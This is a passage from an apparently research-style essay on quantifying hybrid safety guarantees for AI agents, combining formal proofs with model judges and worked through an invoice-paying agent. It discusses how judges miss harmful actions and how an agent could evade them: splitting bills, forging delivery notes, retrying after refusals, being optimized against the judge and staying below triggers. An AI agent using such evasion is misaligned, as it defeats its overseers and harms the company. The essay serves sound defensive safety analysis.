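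An agent's account of its work doesn't always mislead a judge, though. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) randomly varied whether model judges saw a coding agent's closing message and found no detectable effect on how often they accepted faulty code. Those judges could examine the code itself. A persuasive account may mislead judges more when they have to infer consent from a conversation.

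### Routine prompts and plans

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. This shows that the same people stop and think when the question is about something they care about, in language they can follow. It doesn't show that they detect danger in plans thirteen times as often, because people may also reject a safe plan when they prefer a different approach.

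Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often, so awareness of the risk may not be enough to prevent it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners said they gave up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue and too much information.

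Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people without a software background reviewed all 18 actions of a simulated assistant and approved 40% of the seven that went beyond its task. For another 44 people, a model screened the actions first and showed them only ten, including all seven overreaching ones. These people still approved 46% of the seven. Sending overreaching actions to a person for review protects users only if that person refuses them.

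| Human judges | Harmful requests among those they saw | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | One per session | 86% |
| Lay people reviewing every action | 7 of 18 | 40% |
| Lay people reviewing what a model passed on | 7 of 10 | 46% |
| Volunteers with a short description | 6 of 12 | 55% |
| Volunteers with a summary of the consequence | 6 of 12 | 24% |

People did worst in the studies where harmful requests were rarest, which may have been because people stop looking for what they seldom find. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. But harmful requests are usually rare in deployment, so a test in which half the requests are malicious probably understates the miss rate there. The invoice company could measure how often its own managers miss split bills by occasionally planting a fake one among hundreds of real bills.

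### Model judges and expert panels

On some specialist tasks, model judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *DistressBench* (2026) assesses how language models respond to people in crisis. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 between a panel of three models and individual clinicians, compared with 0.64 between clinicians. The higher score doesn't mean the panel is more expert, because a majority vote reduces individual noise, and the panel was chosen as the best of 455 possible panels. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) similarly found that a jury of models matched the scores of expert panels more closely than a second group of human experts did.

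High agreement is not enough for a safety judge, because wrongly accepting and wrongly refusing have different consequences. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the last message in medical conversations and checked whether an AI assistant recognized that it lacked information. Of 50 responses, the stricter of two independent clinicians rated 52% suitably cautious and the other rated 70%, while four model judges rated between 66% and 84% suitably cautious. The sample is small and the clinicians disagreed, but all four model judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician.

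Reliability also varies with the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at identifying explicit harms such as violence. A model's good record at filtering violent text is therefore weak evidence that it can judge payments.

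A judge's reliability also depends on the agent it reviews. Li had three models judge code that 35 versions of a coding agent had written to fix 250 software problems. The judges saw each problem and the proposed fix but couldn't run the code. For the median agent, they accepted between 40% and 66% of the fixes that failed the project's tests. On the same tasks, they accepted failed fixes from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the less capable half. The tests are an imperfect standard, but the likely explanation is that a strong agent's mistakes look more like correct work. If the company upgrades its agent and keeps the same judge, the judge's miss rate may rise.

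### Questions beyond the judge's knowledge

A judge may know too little to recognize a mistake. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) studied this with pairs of language models. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and breaks its argument into small claims. The other, the verifier, challenges the weakest claim and then accepts the answer, rejects it or asks for more. The verifier is a judge because it relies on its own knowledge and doesn't check a formal proof. The researchers treated an answer as reliable if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it.

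On graduate-level science questions, the verdicts from the prover Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its smaller verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, were informative. Answers marked reliable were correct 84% of the time, and the others 52%. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a much harder test across many fields, the same pair's verdicts were misleading. Answers marked reliable were correct 15% of the time, less often than the others, at 22%.

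Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the verifier challenged claims it knew a little about and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. If so, the hardest questions got the least scrutiny. With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the verdicts again helped separate right answers from wrong ones, though only 59% of the answers marked reliable were correct, compared with 31% of the others. Both models had changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the verifier alone.

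Someone has to know which answers are correct to calculate these percentages, although the researchers describe the collapse as a warning sign that needs no correct answers. The invoice company would have the same problem if its judge began reviewing payments under complex construction contracts. A high acceptance rate could mean that the payments were fine or that the judge understood none of them. The company would need an expert to check a sample, and could tell the judge to refuse whenever it can't explain what would make a payment wrong.

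### When two judges make the same mistake

Adding a second judge helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this with a standard formula. If two judges have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same harmful action is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

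Suppose each judge misses 17% of split bills. If their errors are independent, both judges miss 2.9% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both miss 8.0%. With perfect correlation, both miss 17%, so the second judge adds nothing.

Choosing models from different developers can reduce the correlation, but the benefit may be small. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models assess the truth of fixed statements, and read their judgments from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. However, the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the judgments it rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than which family it came from.

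The most capable models may share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the paper's measure, the three provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On a set of safety questions, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

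Larger panels have the same weakness. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Their errors overlap partly because the models are similar and partly because some cases are hard for any model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that mixing models removed only the overlap caused by similarity.

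An agent and its judge can also make the same errors. Auto mode uses Claude models for both. If the agent sincerely misreads "clean up my branches" as covering other people's work, a judge with similar training may read it the same way. Hiding the agent's explanation from the judge doesn't prevent this, because the judge can misread the request on its own.

Evidence that model judges favor related models is mixed. Afrasyab found that judges were more lenient toward models from their own developer, after adjusting for each judge's overall leniency. Li analyzed data on agents that use websites and found that one Claude judge accepted a Claude agent's failures 5.7 percentage points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks. But a Llama judge accepted a Llama agent's failures 7.9 points less often, and most other comparisons showed no clear difference.

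Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The company could ask each judge, in separate questions, whether five payments came from one bill and whether they came from more than one. A judge that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and if both judges answer this way, they share an error. But if the delivery notes convince both judges that there were five bills, they will answer consistently, and the check will find nothing even if they are wrong.

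## Can the combined guarantee be given a number?

A company can put a number on the hybrid guarantee even though real judges make mistakes. To do this, the company replaces the assumption that the judge never accepts anything harmful with error rates, then calculates an upper bound on the risk. The calculation is short, but the error rates are hard to justify.

### A bound for one task

Suppose each of the invoice agent's tasks is to pay one bill. The bound needs four quantities:

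- e is the chance that a harm the formal constraints forbid happens anyway because one of the proof's assumptions fails, as when the bank repeats a payment.
- r is the chance that the agent attempts a residual harm that the verifier accepts, such as splitting the bill.
- c is the coverage, the share of those attempts that reach the judge.
- m is the miss rate, the share of the attempts reaching the judge that the judge accepts.

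An attempted residual harm can get through in two ways. Either the trigger never sends it to the judge, which has probability 1 − c, or the judge sees it and accepts it, which has probability cm. The chance of a formal or a residual harm is at most the sum of the two separate chances, so

risk per task ≤ e + r[(1 − c) + cm].

The table uses invented values to show how the bound behaves. The first row assumes e = 0.000001, r = 0.001, c = 0.9 and m = 0.1, and each later row changes only the values named in it.

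| Case | Bound per task | Most harms to expect in 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.000191 | 0.96 |
| Proof's assumptions never fail (e = 0) | 0.000190 | 0.95 |
| Judge never misses (m = 0) | 0.000101 | 0.51 |
| Every attempt reaches the judge (c = 1) | 0.000101 | 0.51 |
| Agent optimized against the judge (r = 0.01, m = 0.3) | 0.003701 | 18.5 |

In the first row, with the proof in place, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the residue, and the formal part contributes only about half a percent of the bound. Making the proof's assumptions certain would therefore change the bound almost not at all, while either a perfect judge or full coverage would cut it by nearly half. The proof still matters, because without it the agent might break the payment limits every day.

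That conclusion depends on e being tiny. If the bank mishandles one payment in 10,000 and every such error breaks a constraint, e is 0.0001 and the formal part makes up about a third of the total.

In the last row, the agent has learned to split bills more often and to disguise the splits better, and the bound rises about nineteenfold. Even that bound may be too low, because c and e are left unchanged. An agent that gains from fast payment may also learn to stay below the trigger or find places where the world model is wrong.

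### Why an average miss rate doesn't carry over

A judge's miss rate depends on the cases used to measure it. Suppose the company tests its judge on 100 split bills. In 90 of them the split is poorly disguised, and the judge misses three. The other ten come with convincing delivery notes, and the judge misses seven. The overall miss rate is 10%, as in the table's first row.

Now suppose the agent finds that good paperwork gets bills paid and supplies it for 40% of its splits. The judge is as good as before at each kind of case, but its overall miss rate is now 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 3.3%, or 30%. If the agent supplied good paperwork every time, the miss rate would be 70%. This can happen without training, because an agent that drafts ten versions of a payment request and submits the most convincing one is also selecting the version the judge is most likely to miss.

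Testing the judge on the agent's own proposals helps, but those proposals depend on how the judge has behaved so far. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) studied programs that learn to check an AI model's reasoning one step at a time. They call these programs verifiers, but because the programs learn from labeled examples and don't produce proofs, they count as judges for the purposes of a hybrid guarantee.

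In one construction, the model behaves normally until the judge wrongly refuses a correct step, after which it often proposes one particular bad step. Records of the model working with a perfect judge contain no wrongful refusals, so they almost never contain the bad step. A judge trained on those records will either let the bad step through too often or refuse a large share of harmless steps. Training the judge on what the model does after the judge's own mistakes avoids this problem. The construction is artificial, but a company could face a similar problem if it measured a miss rate while careful managers handled refusals and then gave that job to a model.

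### When failure rates can be multiplied

Two safeguards usually fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, because some emergencies are harder than others. Suppose 10% of emergencies are hard, each safeguard independently fails in 1% of the hard ones, and neither fails in the rest. Each safeguard then fails once in 1,000 emergencies overall, and multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in a million. The actual rate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the product.

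*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) identifies a special case in which multiplying is valid. The problem arose at the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that the software had no faults. It was required to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

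Littlewood and Rushby call such a simple channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel never fails, however long it runs. Engineers can't be certain that a channel is perfect, but they can estimate the probability that it is not. Let pA be the chance that the complex channel A fails on a given demand, and pB the chance that the simple channel B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

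P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)
= pA × pB.

The last step is valid because imperfection is a property of B as a whole, so knowing that B has a flaw somewhere gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. With two ordinary channels the step is invalid, because B's failure on a demand is evidence that the demand was hard, and A is more likely to fail on a hard demand. In *Modeling the Probability of Failure on Demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues likewise limit the product to special cases in which one channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

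Nobody knows pA or pB exactly, and doubts about one can raise doubts about the other. If channel A fails in testing, assessors may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for causes that could defeat both channels at once, which gives an approximate bound of C + pA × pB. With C at one in 100,000, pA at one in 1,000 and pB at one in 100, the total is about two in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. British nuclear guidance recommends never claiming less than one in 100,000 for common causes, so a combined estimate that follows it cannot be lower than that.

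A 2005 Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London shows why common causes need a separate term. Two engines stopped although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The aircraft had two computers to control the fuel pumps and used whichever seemed healthier, but a fault kept that one from sending its commands. A separate monitor could warn of low fuel, but the warning system blocked its signal unless both control computers had failed. The designers had misjudged how to tell whether a control computer was healthy, and that one mistake disabled both the pumps and the warning.

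### The judge stands alone in the residue

In a hybrid guarantee, the verifier looks like the possibly perfect channel and the judge like the complex one. For harms that both can catch, the chance that the verifier is flawed can be multiplied by the judge's miss rate. Suppose the judge also looks for payments to unapproved recipients and misses 10% of them, and the verifier has a 1% chance of being flawed. At most 0.1% of attempted payments to unapproved recipients then get through, plus whatever allowance the company adds for common causes of failure, such as a corrupted recipient list that both rely on. That 0.1% is an average over two possibilities. If the verifier is perfect, none of these payments get through, and if it is flawed, up to 10% may get through for as long as the flaw remains.

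A split bill is different because each transfer satisfies every formal constraint, so a perfect verifier accepts all of them. The system can therefore fail even if B is perfect, which contradicts the assumption in the first line of the derivation. A split that reaches the judge gets through with probability m, however strong the proof is.

Littlewood and Rushby require both channels to protect the same critical properties, and they define perfection as having no critical failures, a stronger condition than having a valid proof. Because the proof doesn't cover the residue, multiplying the verifier's tiny failure probability by the judge's miss rate would give the company an impressive number that doesn't measure the risk from split bills.

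Adding a second judge would not make the product valid, because both judges would be ordinary channels whose errors tend to overlap.

### Repeated attempts

The bound counts one attempt per task, but an agent can often try again after a refusal. If the judge misses each harmful attempt independently with probability m, at least one of n attempts gets through with probability 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. Claude Code's classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data out, and the product's limits are three denials in a row and 20 in total. At that miss rate, the chance that at least one independent attempt gets through is about 16% for three attempts and 69% for 20.

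| How the judge errs | One try | Three tries | Twenty tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% chance on each try, independently | 5.7% | 16% | 69% |
| 3% of harms always pass, and the others have a 2.8% chance on each try | 5.7% | 11% | 45% |
| The same verdict every time, with 5.7% of harms passing | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 17% chance on each try, independently | 17% | 43% | 98% |

Correlated errors weaken a panel of judges, but they also make retries less useful to an agent, because a judge that has refused an action once tends to refuse it again.

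Real judges' verdicts fall between independent and identical. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's checker judge the same 24 forbidden actions three times under the original requests, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. So at least 16 got through at least once, and about 22 would have if the verdicts had been independent from one round to the next.

An agent that learns from each refusal can succeed more often than it would if its tries were independent. If its chance of success is 5.7% on the first try, 10% on the second and 20% on the third, it succeeds about 32% of the time within three tries.

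In the bound, m must therefore be the chance that at least one of the permitted attempts succeeds. With the starting values and three independent attempts, m rises from 0.1 to 0.271 and the bound from 0.00019 to about 0.00034. A company that limits retries can reduce this part of the risk without improving its judge.

Correlation also affects how harms are spread across tasks. If the judge misses 5.7% of harmful actions, 100 harmful attempts lead to 5.7 harms on average, whether or not the errors are correlated. But if they are correlated, the company may see no harm for months and then dozens of the same kind in a week, after the agent finds a kind of harmful action that the judge always accepts.

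### What 52 cases can establish

The classifier's 17% miss rate, measured on 52 cases, is compatible with true rates from about 9% to 30%. That range is the usual 95% confidence interval, and it contains every rate p for which the observed 17.3% lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.173 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/52).

With the other starting values unchanged, the risk bound is about 0.00018 at a miss rate of 9% and about 0.00037 at 30%, so sampling error alone can double the result. Narrowing the interval to two percentage points on either side would take a sample of about 1,350 harmful actions. Anthropic says its sample is small because, for each case, Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it.

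A perfect test record is also weaker evidence than it looks. To be 95% confident that a judge's miss rate is below 1%, a company needs to test it on about 300 harmful cases without a miss, and for 0.1% it needs about 3,000. Littlewood and Rushby consider it feasible to establish failure rates as low as one in 10,000 by random testing, provided that test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real operation and testers can tell correct results from incorrect ones. The 95% confidence also depends on these conditions, which are difficult to meet for a judge of residual harms because the agent's behavior changes which cases occur and people may disagree about whether the judge was right.

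The other quantities in the bound are uncertain too. Littlewood and Rushby combine such estimates using the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If engineers are 95% confident that one channel fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that the other has less than a one in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, they can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. Likewise, if the company is 95% confident in a cautious limit for each of e, r, c and m, it can be at least 80% confident in the resulting bound. The company can report that figure honestly, though it may be disappointing.

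### A guarantee against every strategy

For some reviews, the chance of a wrong acceptance has an upper bound that holds whatever the AI system does. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes a person who questions a language model about a claim and decides, after a series of checks, whether to accept it. In the paper's main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must satisfy, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, then repeatedly picks one at random and checks it against the original records.

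The organizer keeps a running score that starts at 1. If a check fails, the organizer rejects the schedule and the review ends. After each passed check, the organizer divides the score by b, an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes that check. The organizer accepts the schedule when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. If b is 0.5 for every check and δ is 5%, the score has to reach 20, so the organizer accepts after five passes, when the score is 32.

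Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the model adapts each answer to the conversation. When the claim is false, each check is like a bet that is fair at best. The score grows by a factor of 1/b with probability at most b and otherwise falls to zero, so it does not increase on average. Because the score also starts at 1 and never goes below zero, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, by a mathematical result called Ville's inequality.

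This kind of soundness is "anytime-valid" because the bound covers the whole review. The reviewer can stop at any point, and can decide when to stop based on earlier answers, as long as acceptance still requires the full score. The checks don't need to be independent.

The theorem does need a justified value for b that holds after every possible conversation. In the schedule example, this value comes from having the organizer check one requirement chosen at random. If the schedule violates at least one of J requirements, this check finds a violation with probability at least 1/J, so b is 1 − 1/J for an organizer who makes no mistakes. If the organizer carries out each check correctly with probability at least h, b rises to 1 − h/J.

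This can be a weak limit. With 100 requirements and a 5% target, even an organizer who makes no mistakes would need 299 passed checks, so checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker. The method is more useful when a single random check exposes a large share of false claims. For example, a quick randomized test for the product of two matrices catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so five passes are enough for a reviewer who makes few mistakes.

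The company can't use its judge's measured miss rate of 17% as b, because that rate is an average over past cases, and forged delivery notes might convince the judge every time. With b at 0.17, two passes would meet the 5% target. But the right value of b for cases with forged notes is 1, and dividing by 1 adds no evidence, however many questions the judge asks.

To justify a limit, the company could draw bills at random from the supplier's records and compare each with the payments. If the agent had split one of 20 bills without the supplier's knowledge, each draw would have a one-in-20 chance of finding it, whatever the agent wrote in its paperwork. Reviewers could also follow up suspicious payments, as long as a known share of their checks remained random. The limit would no longer apply if the supplier were helping the agent, because the supplier's records would be unreliable.

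### The price in false refusals

Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a true claim more chances to be rejected. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that a true claim is accepted. For each check, they multiply the chance that the model answers adequately by the chance that the reviewer makes no mistake, and the bound is the product of these results across all checks. In one of their examples, a review must accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. Any review with 2 to 11 checks meets both targets. A single check accepts too many false claims, and with more than 11, the reviewer's small errors add up to too many rejections of true ones.

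Zhang and colleagues also compare five quick randomized checks of a matrix product with one full multiplication that takes the same total effort. The five checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. The full multiplication accepts a wrong product at most 6.2% of the time and a correct one at least 94% of the time. They assumed the human error rates in both examples, so the numbers illustrate the trade-off and don't measure real reviewers' performance.

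False refusals accumulate over a working session too. Claude Code's classifier wrongly refused 0.4% of harmless actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false refusal over 200 harmless actions is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. Anthropic says each one usually requires a single retry.

A false alarm can do far more harm than that. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, an Airbus A300 whose pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor reset a data system and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while. The monitor had worked as specified. Littlewood and Rushby therefore count both kinds of error in the total risk, multiplying the rate of each by the harm it causes.

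A company could make that comparison for the classifier's second stage, for example, which cut false refusals from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. If one in 1,000 of the actions that reach the classifier is harmful, then for every 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 809 false refusals and lets through about one more harmful action. At that rate, the second stage is worth having only if letting through one harmful action is less bad than about 780 false refusals.

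If each false refusal costs $5 of a manager's time, the break-even cost of a harmful action is about $3,900. A company that would lose $49,500 per harmful action should prefer the stricter first stage on its own, provided its managers can handle more than 800 extra reviews without approving them blindly. The calculation is rough because it relies on the same 52 cases, and the break-even point also depends on how rare harmful actions are.

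This choice is starker for a judge that learns from its mistakes. Balcan and colleagues consider a judge that starts with a finite set of candidate rules, exactly one of which is correct, and is told the right answer after every verdict. If both kinds of error are acceptable, the judge can follow the majority of the rules that are still possible. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so with 1,024 rules the judge makes at most ten mistakes.

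A judge that must never accept anything harmful can accept an action only if every remaining rule allows it. In the worst case, each of the 1,024 rules forbids a different single action. The judge then refuses harmless actions, eliminating one rule each time, and can make 1,023 false refusals before only the correct rule remains. If it were allowed one false acceptance, it could accept every action until it accepted the forbidden one, and that one mistake would identify the correct rule.

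Allowing the judge one false acceptance helps unusually much in that worst case. For an arbitrary set of 1,024 rules, the guaranteed limit on total mistakes falls from 1,023 with no false acceptances to 44 with one and 18 with two. Balcan and colleagues also describe a puzzle in which a judge can learn the rules quickly without accepting a wrong move, so how much a ban on false acceptances raises the limit depends heavily on what the judge has to learn.

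Two of the result's assumptions are hard to meet in the residue. The correct rule has to be among the candidates, but the company uses a judge because nobody could write that rule down. Someone also has to reveal the right answer after each verdict, but the company may never learn that a payment it refused was harmless. Even so, the result gives a reason to decide separately for each kind of harm whether to risk a false acceptance in order to avoid many false refusals. Wrongly accepting one split bill may be reasonable if it avoids hundreds of delayed payments, because the company can review the bill afterward and correct the judge. If a single false acceptance could release a customer's medical records, the company may have to tolerate the hundreds of false refusals.

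## What should a published hybrid guarantee state, and when does it lapse?

If the invoice company advertises its agent as "verified safe", a supplier or insurer might think the guarantee covers more than it does. The proof covers only amounts and recipients, so it doesn't rule out splitting a bill. The judge reviews only the payments that set off the trigger. Both parts of the guarantee can also go out of date, so the claim may not hold next year.

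Cryptography has already had this problem. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that formal verification did not catch in the libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs. Someone who knew only that the libraries were "formally verified" would have had little reason to look for bugs in either place.

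*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), written by one of libcrux's developers, also argues for stating guarantees precisely. An older library, HACL\*, has 245,000 lines of verified source code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Over nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the unverified code.

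### A statement for the invoice agent

The company could publish the following statement instead. The figures are invented.

| Part | Invoice agent 4.2, December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proved | No transfer exceeds $10,000, each day's total stays under $50,000, and every recipient is on the approved list, whatever the judge decides. |
| World model | A ledger of amounts, dates and recipients, and a bank that executes each instruction exactly once. |
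| Judged | Whether transfers defeat the purpose of the $10,000 limit, which is that a manager sees large payments. |
| Judge | A language model, fixed at its October version, with prompt 7. It can only veto. |
| What the judge sees | The week's transfers to that supplier, with bills, purchase orders and delivery notes. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the supplier's own records. |
| Trigger | More than $10,000 to one supplier in seven days, plus a random 2% of other transfers. |
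| Measured errors | The judge missed 24 of 300 split bills (8%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 12%) and wrongly refused 30 of 2,000 honest payments (1.5%). Staff wrote the split bills in October, and the agent had not trained on the judge's verdicts. |
| After a refusal | The company holds the payment and a manager decides. The agent can't resubmit it. A missing verdict counts as a refusal. |
| Unchecked | Most splits spread over several weeks or several companies with one owner, and payments that staff make directly through the bank. |
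| Expiry | March 1, 2027, or earlier if any condition for a new test occurs. |

The statement gives no figure for coverage because the company doesn't know it precisely enough. Suppose 20 attempted splits reached the judge last year, and auditors found no splits in a random sample of 1,000 of the 5,000 transfers the judge never saw. The true rate among those unseen transfers could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 15 splits. Coverage could therefore be anywhere from 57% (20 of 35) to 100%.

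If the company also publishes a single risk bound, it should publish the estimates behind that bound. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites interviews with 19 safety practitioners. Thirteen had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence, and one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single figure.

### Recording the doubts that remain

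Safety engineers already have conventions for such statements. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British professional network, recommends that a case state its scope, assumptions, known deficiencies and limits of validity, and that its owners keep it under version control. ONR's *Safety cases*, guidance for inspectors at the UK's nuclear regulator, calls for a case to identify significant optimism, uncertainty and weakness.

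When these details are missing, reviewers may have to guess what is being claimed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The six reviewers could not tell what counted as severe harm, whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They had to supply their own definition of severe harm, so they may have assessed a different claim from the one DeepMind meant.

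Both papers are based on Assurance 2.0, a method in which people argue for a safety claim, search for reasons the argument might fail, and record any doubts they can't resolve. Someone then has to assess the remaining risk and explicitly accept it. The 2025 paper suggests adding a category for doubts about outside conditions that the developer can't control. For the invoice company, one such doubt is whether the bank will keep executing each instruction exactly once.

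In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for each doubt, covering who raised it, the system version, the reasons, any remedy and its limits, the remaining risk, and what should prompt another look. The company could write one for forged delivery notes. An auditor raised the doubt, and the remedy is to compare a random sample of payments with suppliers' records. The remaining risk is that a supplier helps with the forgery, and the company should reopen the question if the agent gains the ability to create documents.

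### Where VEPA's guarantee begins

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a carefully limited claim. VEPA is a guardrail that allows or blocks an AI agent's actions. A language model first converts each interaction into a typed event, a record with fixed fields such as the action, the recipient and the sensitivity of the data. Precise rules then allow or refuse the event. For example, a rule might block sending confidential data to anyone outside the organization.

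In VEPA, the same event and the same rules always produce the same decision. Nguyen and colleagues state that this guarantee begins only after a language model has produced the event. If the model labels a confidential file "public", the rules will consistently process the wrong event. When no rule applies, a language-model judge can decide, but its decisions are outside the guarantee and it can't override a rule. VEPA therefore combines deterministic rules with a judge, and involves no proof about a world model.

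Even within that boundary, consistent decisions aren't necessarily correct. On two benchmarks, VEPA's final F1 scores for the events its rules covered were 0.81 and 0.76, where 1 would mean no wrong decisions. VEPA's judge also can't block anything that an "allow" rule covers, so it has less power than the invoice company's judge. A reader who saw only the word "verified" would probably miss both points.

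### What makes each part lapse

A proof about fixed code stays valid, but it may stop describing the system in use. Bhargavan calls proofs "living artifacts", and the libcrux developers re-run verification before accepting any code change.

Changes to the outside world are easier to miss. If the bank starts repeating payments, the proof still passes, but the world model is wrong. The company can check for this by comparing its ledger with the bank's records every day. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* warns that if nobody recorded the assumptions behind a safety claim, someone has to investigate to find out what a change affects.

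| Change | Formal claim | Judge's measured performance |
|---|---|---|
| The bank handles timeouts differently | Correct the world model and prove it again | Still applies |
| A manager adds an approved supplier | Holds if the proof covers any list | Still applies if the supplier's paperwork is similar |
| The judge gets a new model, prompt or source of evidence | Holds | Measure both error rates again |
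| The company changes the trigger | Holds | Estimate coverage again, and the error rates if different cases now reach the judge |
| The company installs a stronger agent | Holds if the verifier checks every transfer, otherwise prove it again | Measure error rates and coverage again |

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a language-model judge that read the conversation before each change an airline-booking agent tried to make. The agent succeeded in all five attempts at 38% of its tasks with the original judge model, and at 16% with a model that ran locally. These are task completion rates, not miss rates, but they show why results for one judge don't carry over to another. A more capable model isn't automatically a safe replacement either. Yang and colleagues found that theirs stopped returning usable verdicts in Claude Code.

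The company may need a new test even if it hasn't changed the judge. Li found that judges accepted more failed work from stronger agents. The DeepMind review raises a related concern, that the safety case relies on the AI lacking certain abilities, and developers are actively trying to improve some of them. The review therefore says a safety case should explain what observed behavior would make it invalid.

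The invoice company could plant 30 fake split bills among its real ones each month and withdraw the published error rates if the judge misses six or more. If the true miss rate stays at 8%, the judge would miss that many by chance in about 3% of months. If it rises to 30%, the test would detect the change in about 92% of months. The fake bills have to resemble the agent's recent proposals, or the judge may keep passing a test that no longer reflects the work it does.

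The formal claim can remain in force when the conditional part lapses. Until someone retests the judge, the company could have managers review every payment that sets off the trigger.

### How a verdict becomes a rule

Some cases can eventually move from the judge to the verifier. Suppose the judge keeps refusing groups of transfers that cite the same bill number and together exceed $10,000. Once the engineers add bill numbers to the world model, they can turn that pattern into a formal constraint. The verifier will then block such groups even if the judge would have missed them.

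VEPA automates a similar step. After people label some past events as safe or unsafe, a language model proposes changes to the rules. A deterministic checker rejects any malformed rule and any pair of rules that would give opposite decisions on the same event. Passing this check shows that the rules are consistent, but not that they are right, so a new rule also needs supporting evidence before it takes effect.

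With the default settings, a rule needs 13 supporting labeled events if none contradict it, about 32 if one does and about 51 if two do. These thresholds bring the median estimate of the rule's error rate below 5%. That is a low bar, because under the same statistical model there is still almost a 50% chance that the true rate is above 5%. For 95% confidence that it is below 5%, a rule with no contradictions would need 58 supporting events. Nguyen and colleagues add that the estimates may be optimistic, because some of the same events may have suggested the rule. If later evidence contradicts an active rule, VEPA can deactivate it.

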